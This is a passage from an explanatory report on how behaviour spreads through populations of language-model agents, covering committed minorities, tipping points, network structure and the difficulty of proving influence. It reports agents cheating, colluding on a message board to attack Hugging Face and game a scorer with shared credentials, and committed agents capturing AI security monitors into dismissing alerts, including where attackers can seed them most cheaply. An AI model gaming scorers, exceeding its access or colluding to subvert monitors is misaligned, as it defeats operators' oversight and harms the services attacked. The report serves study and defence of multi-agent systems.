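The rows are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, and the researchers ran three trials with them rather than ten. The other groups had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. All four models are also several generations old.

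### Why a small test group can mislead

A group of 24 may behave differently from a group of thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than was practical to run with the models themselves. The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words, and included no committed agents.

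As groups grew, one word won more often, until the other never won. For GPT-4o and one pair of words, the winning word's share of runs rose from 63% in the smallest group shown to 72%, 98% and finally 100% in larger groups. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to adopt the less favoured word, but these chance effects average out in a large group. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations never reached agreement.

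Testing agents one at a time didn't reveal which word a group would settle on. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same preferences on all four models, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

An operator who ran twenty trials with a small group might therefore see mixed results and conclude that the outcome could go either way, although the full population would reach the same outcome every time. The critical share may depend less on group size. In Centola and colleagues' model, it hardly changed as the group size varied from 20 to 100,000 people, but Flint and colleagues did not test this for language models.

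### When a group gets stuck

Some groups can settle on either of two outcomes, depending on where they start. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) looked for this in groups of 50 agents, each holding one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and replied with the one it chose to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

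For almost all of these combinations, one formula described the probability P that an agent chose the first opinion:

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The strength of conformity is β, and h is the bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

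Suppose β is 2 and the bias h toward the first opinion is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, and if the group starts evenly split, nearly everyone ends up holding that opinion. But if more than about 60% of agents start with the second opinion, conformity outweighs the bias, and more than 95% end up holding the second. With a stronger bias of 0.4, the group would settle on the first opinion from any starting point.

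Starting from an even split, groups on Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with the second opinion, nearly every group kept it. The same model always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. By the formula, a Gemma group could get stuck on the opinion it would not have reached from an even split for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, but the term refers only to this reversal, not to whether the opinion is harmful.

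A temporary minority can have a lasting effect on a group like this. When 35 committed agents joined the 50 Gemma agents, the group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that opinion after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

The formula also predicts how large the committed minority must be to change the majority. In the example with a bias of 0.1, overturning the favoured opinion takes 28 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones (22% of the total), while overturning the other opinion takes 11 (10% of the total). The tipping points De Marzo and colleagues measured clustered around such predictions, and some were below 10 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones.

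More advanced models followed the majority more closely in this study, the opposite of the general pattern in the song experiment. The results may differ because De Marzo and colleagues switched off or minimised reasoning in several models and gave agents no information except the others' opinions, whereas the song agents had lyrics to judge.

### Forecasting an attack from normal behaviour

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave agents some evidence on which to base their decision. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B acted as security monitors, and all saw the same alert about a large data transfer. They met in random pairs and chose whether to escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it, again earning points for matching. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always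 dismissed the alert.

The main alert was deliberately borderline. A single agent dismissed it about 35% of the time, and groups with no committed agents about 53%.

The researchers wanted to predict the effect of an attack before running it. From the 15 normal rounds, they measured a response function, the probability that an agent dismisses after seeing between zero and five dismissals in its last five encounters. They then looked for a dismissal rate that would sustain itself. With four committed agents, for example, they forecast that the honest agents would dismiss about 65% of the time. Counting the committed agents, about 77% of all choices would then be dismissals, and according to the response function, honest agents who see that many will dismiss 65% of the time.

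The forecasts for two, four and five committed agents were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. The forecasts were very close, but the test was easy to pass, because a constant guess of 65% would also have stayed within Magistrali and Shani's tolerance of five percentage points all three times. In later tests with up to 48 agents, every forecast was also within five points, but those for groups under attack were consistently two to three points too high. A forecast based on testing a single agent did much worse, overestimating dismissals on the borderline alert by 18 points.

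The study also examined when a group would be "captured", meaning that at least 75% of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. The idea of capture draws on Kramers' escape theory, a 1940 account of how random motion can carry something out of a stable state. In a valley that is constantly shaking, most shakes roll a ball only partway up the side, but eventually a run of them carries it over the ridge into the next valley. The higher the ridge, the longer this usually takes. In the naming game, a committed minority below the critical size has to wait for this kind of escape to change the majority.

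Magistrali and Shani borrowed only the idea that capture happens at a random time. They did not estimate the height of any barrier between stable states, and their forecast predicts where the system will settle, not when it might leave that state. Their fitted response function gives only one stable state, which moves gradually towards dismissal as the number of committed agents grows, without a sudden jump.

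Their capture results looked less like a tipping point when the researchers ran more groups. In 20-round attacks, no groups with one or two committed agents were captured, but two of four were captured with three and all four with four. That would put the critical size at 25–33%, close to the human figure. When the researchers ran eight groups at each size, however, only two were captured with three committed agents and three with four. One of eight groups with no committed agents also met the definition of capture. If honest agents already dismiss the alert more than half the time, chance will sometimes push that rate past 75% for three rounds.

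A group with one valley should recover once the attackers leave. On average, the honest agents returned to roughly their earlier rate of dismissal, although many individual groups remained more than five points from where they had started. This contrasts with the Gemma groups that kept their new opinion. The model may partly explain the difference, because De Marzo and colleagues could not trap groups on Llama 3.1 8B with the gender question either.

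### From names and opinions to forbidden actions

Magistrali and Shani also tested an explicit rule that monitors must not dismiss an alert while a required audit record was missing. Six of the twelve agents were committed to dismissing it anyway. The other six dismissed it only 1.1% of the time, about as often as in groups with no committed agents, and 4.9% of the time when the committed agents gave a persuasive reason. With the same model and the same number of committed agents, honest agents had dismissed the borderline alert 69% of the time, so the clear rule probably explains most of the difference. If there is a critical number of committed agents for breaking this rule, it is more than half the group.

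A critical minority size from the naming game would apply to a forbidden act only if agents cared mainly about matching one another. In the game, either name works equally well, so matching is an agent's only reason to prefer one. An agent that can finish its task honestly doesn't need the others to be honest and gains nothing by copying their cheating. But an agent that is stuck may gain a great deal by copying a cheat that works, even if only one other agent has used it.

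The agents would also have to be open to persuasion. Some models in the earlier cheating experiment never cheated, or almost always did, whatever their peer said. In a mixed population, agents that never break the rule act as a committed minority for the old behaviour. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* finds that once such a group is large enough, the tipping point disappears, and adding committed agents on the other side increases support for the new behaviour only gradually.

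For a threshold from the naming game to apply elsewhere, what agents see would have to reflect what the population does. In the naming game, every meeting with a follower of the old name counts in that name's favour. On the July message board, a refusal that an agent kept to itself had no such effect on other agents. As De Marzo and colleagues point out, agents respond to the opinions they observe, so a minority that posts more than its share has the influence of a larger one. A minority placed on hubs, the agents with the most connections, would have a similar advantage.

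Reaching a majority matters less when the act is harmful. The smaller minorities in the human experiment failed to change the majority, and only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. If 6% of 1,000 agents joined an attack, there would be 60 attackers, and an agent that later returned to its task could not undo the damage.

Because of these differences, no single percentage can be applied to forbidden acts. The cascade in Vaid's networks followed one planted cheat among 256 agents, or 0.4%, though some agents would have cheated anyway. On the July board, about 20% of the agents were involved before participation surged. The similarity to the human tipping point is probably a coincidence, because nothing indicates that these early participants were committed to an attack, and the newly posted method might have drawn in the others even if far fewer had been involved.

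## Which network structures help or hinder a cascade

In most experiments on committed minorities, any agent could meet any other. Deployed agents usually see only some others, such as the agent before them in a pipeline, the members of their own team, or whoever posts on a shared board. A network describes who can see whom. An agent's contacts are the agents it can see, and a hub is an agent with far more contacts than average. Agents with identical thresholds can produce a complete cascade or none at all, depending on how the network connects them.

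### Too few contacts, or too many

A behaviour that starts with a single agent spreads best when agents have a moderate number of contacts. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, showed this for agents that join once a set share of their contacts have joined. If that threshold is 18%, an agent with five contacts joins as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but an agent with six contacts needs two to join first, because one in six is only about 17%. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if one contact is enough to recruit it. At first, no agent has two contacts who have joined, so the behaviour can spread only through vulnerable agents.

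At this threshold, large cascades occur only when agents have between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer, the network breaks up into small pieces, and the behaviour can't leave the piece where it started. With more, most agents have too many contacts for one of them to matter. Watts's condition for a large cascade is:

Σ k(k − 1)v(k)p(k) / z > 1

Here p(k) is the share of agents with k contacts, v(k) is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. The left-hand side is the average number of new agents that see the behaviour each time it reaches one more agent. In a random network with an average of three contacts, this number is about 1.9, so the behaviour can spread widely. With an average of eight contacts, it is about 0.3, and the behaviour dies out.

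Near the upper limit of connectivity, large cascades are rare but reach almost every agent. In networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts, only one of Watts's 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, and it spread to essentially the whole network. Once the vulnerable agents have joined, the others see several active contacts at once, so the behaviour spreads through the rest of a dense network. An operator could see hundreds of small disturbances fade and have no warning before one spreads this widely.

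Large cascades are possible in more networks when agents have a wider range of thresholds. But if the number of contacts varies widely between agents, a randomly chosen agent is less likely to start a large cascade, because the agents that are easiest to recruit have few contacts to pass the behaviour to. Hubs are more likely to start one. Near the limits of the conditions that allow large cascades, the chance of one is roughly proportional to the seed's number of contacts, so a hub with 50 contacts is about ten times as likely to start one as an agent with five.

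### Clusters that keep a behaviour out

A behaviour can take over one part of a network and still fail to spread to the next. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked how high agents' thresholds can be before a behaviour that starts in a small group can no longer spread through an infinite population. No network has a limit above one half. A line of agents who each see one neighbour on either side reaches that limit, because the next agent in the line always sees one active contact out of two.

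Suppose instead that the agents work in clusters of nine, arranged in a row. Each agent sees the eight others in its cluster and one agent in each neighbouring cluster. When a whole cluster has joined, each agent in a neighbouring cluster sees one active contact out of ten. The behaviour can spread to that cluster only if the threshold is 10% or lower.

Morris measures a group's cohesion by the smallest share of contacts that any member has within the group. In a group with a cohesion of 0.9, at most 10% of any member's contacts are outsiders. If every member's threshold is above 10%, outsiders alone can't recruit anyone in the group. Cohesion can also protect a harmful behaviour that has already taken hold inside a group, so two behaviours may persist side by side.

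This result is compatible with the two-group model of Harris and Topaz, in which greater separation made a cascade easier to start, because the two concern different risks. Separation keeps out a cascade that begins elsewhere, but it also removes outsiders' restraining influence on a cluster whose members are close to joining. An operator who divides agents into isolated teams would limit how far a cascade could travel but might make one more likely within a team.

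Extra contacts can also help a behaviour spread. On a square grid where each agent sees its four nearest neighbours, Morris's limit is a quarter. If agents also see their four diagonal neighbours, the limit rises to three-eighths. Neighbouring agents then share some contacts, so an agent at the edge of the spread sees several participants at once.

### Why a single long link may not be enough

News travels quickly along links between distant groups, because people can pass it on after hearing it once. Granovetter argued in the 1970s that acquaintances are valuable because they link people to circles that their close friends don't know. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) showed that this argument fails for behaviour that people adopt only after several others have.

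A complex contagion is a behaviour that people adopt only after contact with two or more different sources, so hearing from the same person twice doesn't count. Several sources may be necessary because joining is more beneficial when others have joined, because additional sources make a claim more credible or the behaviour seem more legitimate, or because excitement builds up in a crowd. The first three reasons have clear counterparts in agents' reasons for joining.

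Suppose agents form a ring in which each sees the two nearest agents on each side and joins once two of its contacts have joined. If agents 1 and 2 are active, agent 3 sees both and joins, then agent 4 sees agents 2 and 3 and joins, and so on around the ring. A single link from agent 2 to agent 50 does not spread the behaviour there, because agent 50 sees only one participant. Starting the behaviour on the far side takes three links from the active group. Two recruit agent 50, and the third, together with agent 50, recruits agent 51. The behaviour can then spread to their neighbours.

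Centola and Macy replaced local links with random ones, so each shortcut also weakened the network nearby. In a ring of 16 agents, three randomly moved links almost never form a usable bridge and almost always break the local chain. On a grid of 40,000 agents with eight neighbours each, a moderate amount of rewiring could speed up a complex contagion with a low threshold, but beyond a critical amount the contagion abruptly stopped spreading.

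These simulations mostly assume that an agent never joins below its threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found the opposite effect when adoption is somewhat random, and recommended creating long links, rather than links between people who share contacts, to increase spread. An agent that occasionally joins after seeing one participant can carry the behaviour across a single link. Since language-model agents don't have sharp thresholds, an operator can't assume that a narrow connection between two teams will stop a cascade.

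### What a public channel adds

Some actions are worthwhile only if enough others act at the same time. Each agent then needs to know that others are willing and that those others know enough to go ahead. In a standard illustration, four people would each protest if at least three took part. Each knows only how willing their own contacts are.

Suppose the four are linked in a square, so each has two contacts. Person 1 knows that persons 2 and 4 are willing, which makes three including person 1. But person 2 doesn't know whether person 4 is willing, and person 1 doesn't know whether person 3 is. If person 3 were unwilling, person 2 would know of only two willing people and stay at home, so person 1 can't count on person 2. Everyone faces the same doubt, so nobody protests.

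If the same number of links instead connects persons 1, 2 and 3 to one another, and person 4 to just one of them, the first three can protest because each knows that all three are willing, knows that the others know it, and so on. This shared awareness is called common knowledge.

*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) proved that a communication network helps coordination in exactly two ways. It informs later joiners about earlier ones, and it creates common knowledge among people who join at the same stage. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe found that this common knowledge comes from cliques, which are groups whose members are all linked to one another. Earlier threshold models leave out common knowledge, and Chwe concluded that they overstate how fragile collective action is.

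A message board can act as one large clique, since each reader knows that others can read the same posts. Private messages with identical wording wouldn't have this effect. But agents read at different times, and a post doesn't show who has read it, though replies and acknowledgements help to show this. Common knowledge matters less when an agent can benefit by acting alone, such as by copying a working cheat, than when a plan fails unless several agents carry out their parts together.

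### A chain, a team, clusters and a board

To compare common arrangements of agents, take 100 agents and two possible rules for joining. Under the share rule, an agent joins when at least 20% of its contacts have joined. Under the count rule, it joins when at least two have, however many contacts it has. The arrangements are:

- a chain of handovers, in which each agent sees only the one before it
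- a team in which 99 workers see only a coordinator, who sees them all
- ten clusters of ten in a row, in which all the members of a cluster see one another and a single link joins each pair of neighbouring clusters
- one board on which everyone sees everyone else.

The table gives the fewest seeds that can bring in all 100 agents, assuming that the seeds are in the best positions.

| Arrangement | Share rule: 20% of contacts | Count rule: two contacts |
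|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | No recruitment possible |
| Team | 1, the coordinator | No worker can be recruited |
| Clusters | 11 | 11 |
| Board | 20 | 2 |

The board is the hardest arrangement to tip under the share rule and the easiest under the count rule. Under the share rule, 19 seeds recruit nobody, because every other agent sees only 19 of its 99 contacts taking part, just under the 20% needed. A twentieth seed brings in all the remaining agents at once. Under the count rule, two seeds are enough to bring in everyone.

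In the clustered network, two seeds in the same cluster recruit the rest of it under either rule. The spread then stops because the only agent in the neighbouring cluster that sees the activity has just one active contact. Each of the other nine clusters needs its own seed to supply the second. Position matters most in the team network, where the coordinator can recruit all the workers under the share rule, but 20 workers must join before the coordinator does.

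The chain has a different weakness, because a single refusal stops it. If each agent has a 90% chance of continuing the behaviour, a long chain carries it through only nine more agents on average. On a board, a refusal doesn't stop the behaviour from spreading, because every other reader can still see the participants.

Real arrangements often combine these features. In July, an agent that ignored the board's coordinator could still learn about the attack from other agents' posts.

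The table also assumes that agents notice everything within view, which is unrealistic on a busy board. Suppose a board holds 1,000 messages and each agent reads 50 at random. If one message reports a successful shortcut, an agent has a 5% chance of seeing it. If 20 messages report it, the agent has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one, but only a 26% chance of seeing two or more. Crowding therefore holds back a behaviour most when agents need to see it reported by several sources before they adopt it.

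That protection disappears if agents draw attention to an activity. An alert or a dedicated place on the board can show the same report to nearly every reader. Once most new messages concern one activity, even an agent that reads only ten of them will probably see several participants.

### Measuring how agents respond to their contacts

In November 2026, Baumann and Starnini measured whether agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model, follow a share rule or a count rule. They told each agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The agent then decided whether to share it.

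The simulations ran cascades on three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. A sparse random network had an average of two contacts per agent, and a denser one had five. The third averaged almost six but contained hubs. Most of its agents had three to five contacts, while the largest hub had 155. The seeds were a random fraction of the agents. An agent that declined to share got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared, and an agent that had shared could not reverse it.

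The response function, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares a post in a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared it. To measure it, the researchers queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, or about two million times per post. With the same 20% of contacts sharing, agents with more contacts were more likely to share. An agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

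With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of them had, which is about six or seven contacts. With 152 contacts, it needed only 8–12%, but that is about 12 to 18 contacts. The required percentage fell as the number of contacts grew, while the required number rose, so a large board would be easier to tip than a fixed-percentage rule predicts, but harder than a fixed-number rule predicts.

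The content of the post mattered most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents shared the other three posts between 2% and 23% of the time.

An agent's repeated chances to share also add up. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is:

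F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the chance is 10% at each of the first three decisions, the agent has a 27% chance of sharing by the third. Baumann and Starnini put F into an existing theory of network cascades to predict how many seeds would lead at least half the agents to share.

| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Network with hubs |
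|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The full simulations, which queried the model at every decision, gave similar results. On the network with hubs, the cascades tipped at 5.6% to 14.7% of agents. On the sparse network, only the gun post tipped suddenly, at about 3%, while the other posts spread gradually as the number of seeds grew. Watts's condition helps to explain the difference. Its value on the sparse network was 0.79 for the gun post and at most 0.33 for the others. Because every value was below 1, a single seed would probably have failed, but the gun post's value was close enough to 1 for a small group of seeds to succeed.

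For every post, the network with hubs cascaded more easily than the denser random network. Watts had found that hubs make a network less vulnerable to random seeds, but in that model every agent needed the same share of its contacts to join before it did. Here, agents with many contacts needed a smaller share, which probably made the hubs easier to recruit. The cascades also started from many seeds rather than one.

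### Why one response curve gives the wrong forecast

An operator who measures agents only in one large group may mispredict how a cascade spreads among agents with fewer contacts. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. If the response depended on the proportion of contacts sharing a post, seeds making up 0.5% of agents were predicted to tip every network for every post, because an agent with three contacts would see a third of them sharing after only one did, well above the proportion that moves an agent with 155. If it depended on the number of contacts sharing, a post was predicted to barely spread beyond its seeds, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen of them share.

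Averaging the responses across agents with different numbers of contacts also failed. The simplest average gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it. On the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but received 94% of the weight. The resulting forecasts of the tipping points were at most 1%, compared with 4–13% when the theory used the full response function.

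Better weighting reduced the average error in the forecast cascade size from 14 percentage points to about 8. Some forecasts were too low. For the gun post on the sparse network, the simple average gave a 45% chance of sharing after one in three contacts had shared, instead of 82%, and the forecast missed a cascade that happened.

No standard correction can fix the averaging error, because it depends on which combinations of m and k agents meet during the cascade. The error is largest near the tipping point, where a reliable forecast matters most. It vanished in networks where every agent had the same number of contacts, and grew as the numbers of contacts became more unequal, even when their average stayed the same.

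The close match between the full forecasts and the simulations is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers the researchers had measured. Agents on a real board also read arguments and see who is posting. According to earlier research that Baumann and Starnini cite, Twitter users with many contacts were less likely to share any given message because their attention was divided. The experiment avoided this problem by giving every agent an accurate total.

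The results also come from one small model, one prompt that encouraged sharing, and four posts. The networks had few tight clusters, so the results provide little evidence about the barriers Morris described. Sharing an opinion broke no rule, so the percentages in the table aren't estimates for forbidden acts. Operators could use the method to study such acts if they test agents with as many contacts as the agents will have in use.

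### Hubs as the cheapest place to start

A committed minority's position in the network can matter more than its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* using the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. They simulated up to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network, using choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for four models. The study covered eleven pairs of words.

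The network usually changed how quickly a population agreed. With three of the models, populations agreed more slowly on sparser networks. When each agent had only four contacts, QwQ-32B populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as populations in which any two agents could meet. Llama 3.1 70B didn't follow this pattern for most pairs of words.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every condition. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In fully connected groups of 10,000, for example, "she" always beat "he", but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four contacts.

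In one case, network structure determined whether the population agreed at all. Fully connected groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old", but groups of that size always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers kept the number of contacts but reshuffled the partners before every exchange, so it depended on lasting local relationships.

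Passaro and colleagues then started populations of 10,000 with an established word and added committed agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that changed the population's word in at least half of the runs. On the network with the largest hubs, the median was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. On a network with more equal numbers of contacts, the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%, in the same order. Apart from some ties, hub positions required the smallest share and the least connected positions the largest in every condition.

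Hubs have this advantage partly because they take part in more exchanges. In the study's main version of the game, an agent with 55 contacts played about 14 times as often as one with four. An attacker who controlled a hub would only need its agent to keep repeating the same choice, without any malicious code or self-copying prompt.

The effect of sparse connections depended on the model. For Phi-4's favoured words, a randomly placed minority had to make up 29% of a fully connected population to overturn it, but only 13% of one with four contacts per agent. For Llama's favoured words, the required share rose from 24% to 31%. Restricting contacts may therefore protect a population running on one model but make one running on another easier to overturn.

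### The case that wiring hardly matters

Dhayalkar (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, a paper from the same month. Agents stated, as a percentage, their confidence in a claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each agent then saw a peer's percentage, and Dhayalkar measured how the agent's own confidence changed. The study made 73,080 of these measurements on eight models.

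Classical theories of consensus assume that people move towards the average of the opinions they see. Two people who are 40% and 60% confident might move to 45% and 55%, leaving their average at 50%. The models often did not follow this pattern. If two agents with the same starting opinions moved to 50% and 65%, their average would rise to 57.5%, and the next exchange could raise it further. Repeated many times, a small drift like this can bring a population to the same level of confidence regardless of where it started or who talks to whom. When two agents clearly disagreed, between 5% and 24% of revisions, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's opinion.

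Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. For all eight models, the network's connectivity and average number of contacts explained essentially none of the variation in final confidence on their own. In experiments with 12 live agents on four kinds of network, changing the network moved a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Wording also affected the outcome on identical networks, where the final confidence of populations running on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure.

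Some runs included committed agents that stayed at 95% confidence. Raising their share to 10% moved the average by at most 15 points, but it cut the proportion of runs that reached consensus from 91% to 17% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents split a population rather than win it over.

Part of that fragmentation may be an artefact of how consensus was measured. Dhayalkar counted a run as a consensus if the standard deviation of confidence was below 0.12. If all the ordinary agents settle on 30% while a committed tenth of the population stays at 95%, the standard deviation across everyone is about 0.2. So if the measure includes the committed agents, the run would not count as a consensus even though the ordinary agents agree perfectly.

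### Do the two papers conflict?

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they put different models through different tasks and measured different outcomes.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the same word as a partner | State confidence in a claim |
| Reason to follow others | A reward for matching | Only the peer's stated confidence |
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
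| Main outcomes | Speed, winning word, minority needed to replace it | Average confidence after 30 rounds |
| Committed agents | As many as necessary, in chosen or random positions | Up to 10% of the population |

Passaro and colleagues found that the same word nearly always won whatever the network, and Dhayalkar found that the network hardly affected final confidence. In both studies, the model's own tendencies mostly decided where the population ended up. Dhayalkar's measure of final confidence doesn't capture how quickly the population got there.

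Much of the difference between the results on committed agents comes from the tasks. In the naming game, the population can settle on either word, and each agent that switches makes the new word more rewarding for the next. A committed minority can therefore push the population from one word to the other. In the confidence task, agents' opinions often drift to the same point wherever they start. A minority that pulls the other way can spread those opinions out without creating a new stable state.

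Dhayalkar's minorities may also have been too small to reach a tipping point. In the naming game, randomly placed committed agents on the network with large hubs needed a median share of 16%, so a test that stopped at 10% would have missed the tipping point in most cases. Dhayalkar varied how many agents were committed but not whether they occupied hubs, so the results don't contradict the finding that targeting hubs takes the fewest committed agents.

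Network structure affects the naming game and the sharing of posts, so the claim that it doesn't matter is too broad. The claim does fit tasks in which a model's drift outweighs what its peers do. For unsanctioned behaviour, the effect of structure depends largely on how strongly the model responds to its peers. Some models in the earlier cheating experiment behaved much the same whatever their peer said, so rearranging their contacts would probably have changed little. The DeepSeek agents followed their peer closely, and for agents like these, who sees whom could determine whether one agent's cheating spreads.

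## Identical copies, mixed models and the problem of proving influence

Network structure matters only to the extent that agents respond to one another, and records of their actions may not show how much they do. Copies of one model working on the same task tend to act alike even without contact. If a hundred copies take a forbidden shortcut within an hour, they may have learned it from one another, or each may have thought of it alone. Keeping them apart would help only if they were learning it from one another.

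### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied when a researcher can tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members, and called the difficulty the reflection problem. He explained the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). A person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

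*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), an earlier draft of the article, uses the example of teenagers who drop out of school. A pupil may be more likely to drop out because many others at the school do, which is an endogenous effect. The other pupils' backgrounds, such as how well off their families are, may also influence the pupil, whether or not those others drop out. Or pupils at the same school may behave alike because they face similar conditions and have similar characters. Only an endogenous effect can drive a cascade, because only then does each dropout make the next more likely.

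Suppose each of a group of identical copies has a chance c + bS of joining, where S is the share of agents that join, c is each agent's chance of joining if no others do, and b is the strength of the influence. Because the copies are identical, the share that joins equals each agent's chance of joining. So S = c + bS, which gives S = c/(1 − b).

| Strength of influence, b | Chance of joining alone, c | Share that joins, S |
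|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 60% |

An operator who sees 60% of the copies join can't tell these populations apart, and running more identical copies wouldn't help. But isolating the agents would leave participation at 60% in the first population and cut it to 12% in the last.

Influence can be measured when agents in the same group differ in their own circumstances and the groups also differ on average. An operator could assign agents to two boards at random, then give impossible tasks to 80% of the agents on one board and 20% on the other. If agents with solvable tasks joined the unsanctioned behaviour more often on the first board, the other agents there must have influenced them, though possibly through their complaints rather than their participation.

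### Agents that meet are already alike

The July agents usually found their board because they were stuck, not through random assignment, and being stuck also gave them a reason to attack. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that researchers can't separate homophily from influence using only records of who knows whom and who did what if the traits that shape both ties and behaviour are hidden. They have to observe those traits or make strong assumptions about them.

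"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" starts with a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. Both might jump because they like thrills, which is also why they are friends. Or the bridge might be falling apart, making it safer to jump than to stay. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only in the first case.

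Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Friends tend to be similar, so his friend Ian probably likes them too, which makes Ian more likely to jump. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. The order of the jumps doesn't show whether Joey influenced Ian, because the prediction works just as well if Ian jumps a week later.

One popular test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped both friendships and behaviour, and nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of the networks, the estimates still differed in the direction the test treats as a sign of influence.

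Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people with the same trait tended to be friends, and everyone copied friends' choices between two options. The trait had no effect on the choices, but after a while it predicted them, because each cluster of similar people had drifted towards one option or the other. Similarly, a habit that spread by chance among copies of one AI model could look like a disposition of that model.

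*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from the effect of shared surroundings. In its example of homophily, two students might become friends because both have injuries, and both might gain weight because of those injuries. A group of friends might also gain weight because a fast-food restaurant opened nearby, which would be an effect of their surroundings. Copies on one board can have both problems at once, since they share a model and often a task.

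Operators have an advantage over sociologists in proving influence. They know each agent's model, instructions and task, and they can log everything it reads, so fewer relevant traits are hidden. They can also rerun the same agents without the board.

### What the Hugging Face records can separate

The July records cover only agents that used the board. They leave out the natural comparison group, agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found the board. If many of those agents had also tried to break into Hugging Face, the shared predicament would explain much of the attack.

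That predicament probably explains why nearly all the joiners wanted to know about the scorer. It explains less well what they then did, because many of them used credentials or a method that agent 38148c had found and posted. Using another agent's credential leaves a trail between the two agents, which a similar motive doesn't. The trail is good evidence of recruitment for those steps, but it leads back to one agent's posts, so it doesn't show that each new participant made others more likely to join.

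The new batches of agents inflate the raw counts, and message traffic peaked on 11 July, when the most agents were running. But the launches can't explain why over 90% of established users took part, because Wijk and colleagues counted only agents that were on the board at least four hours before the attack.

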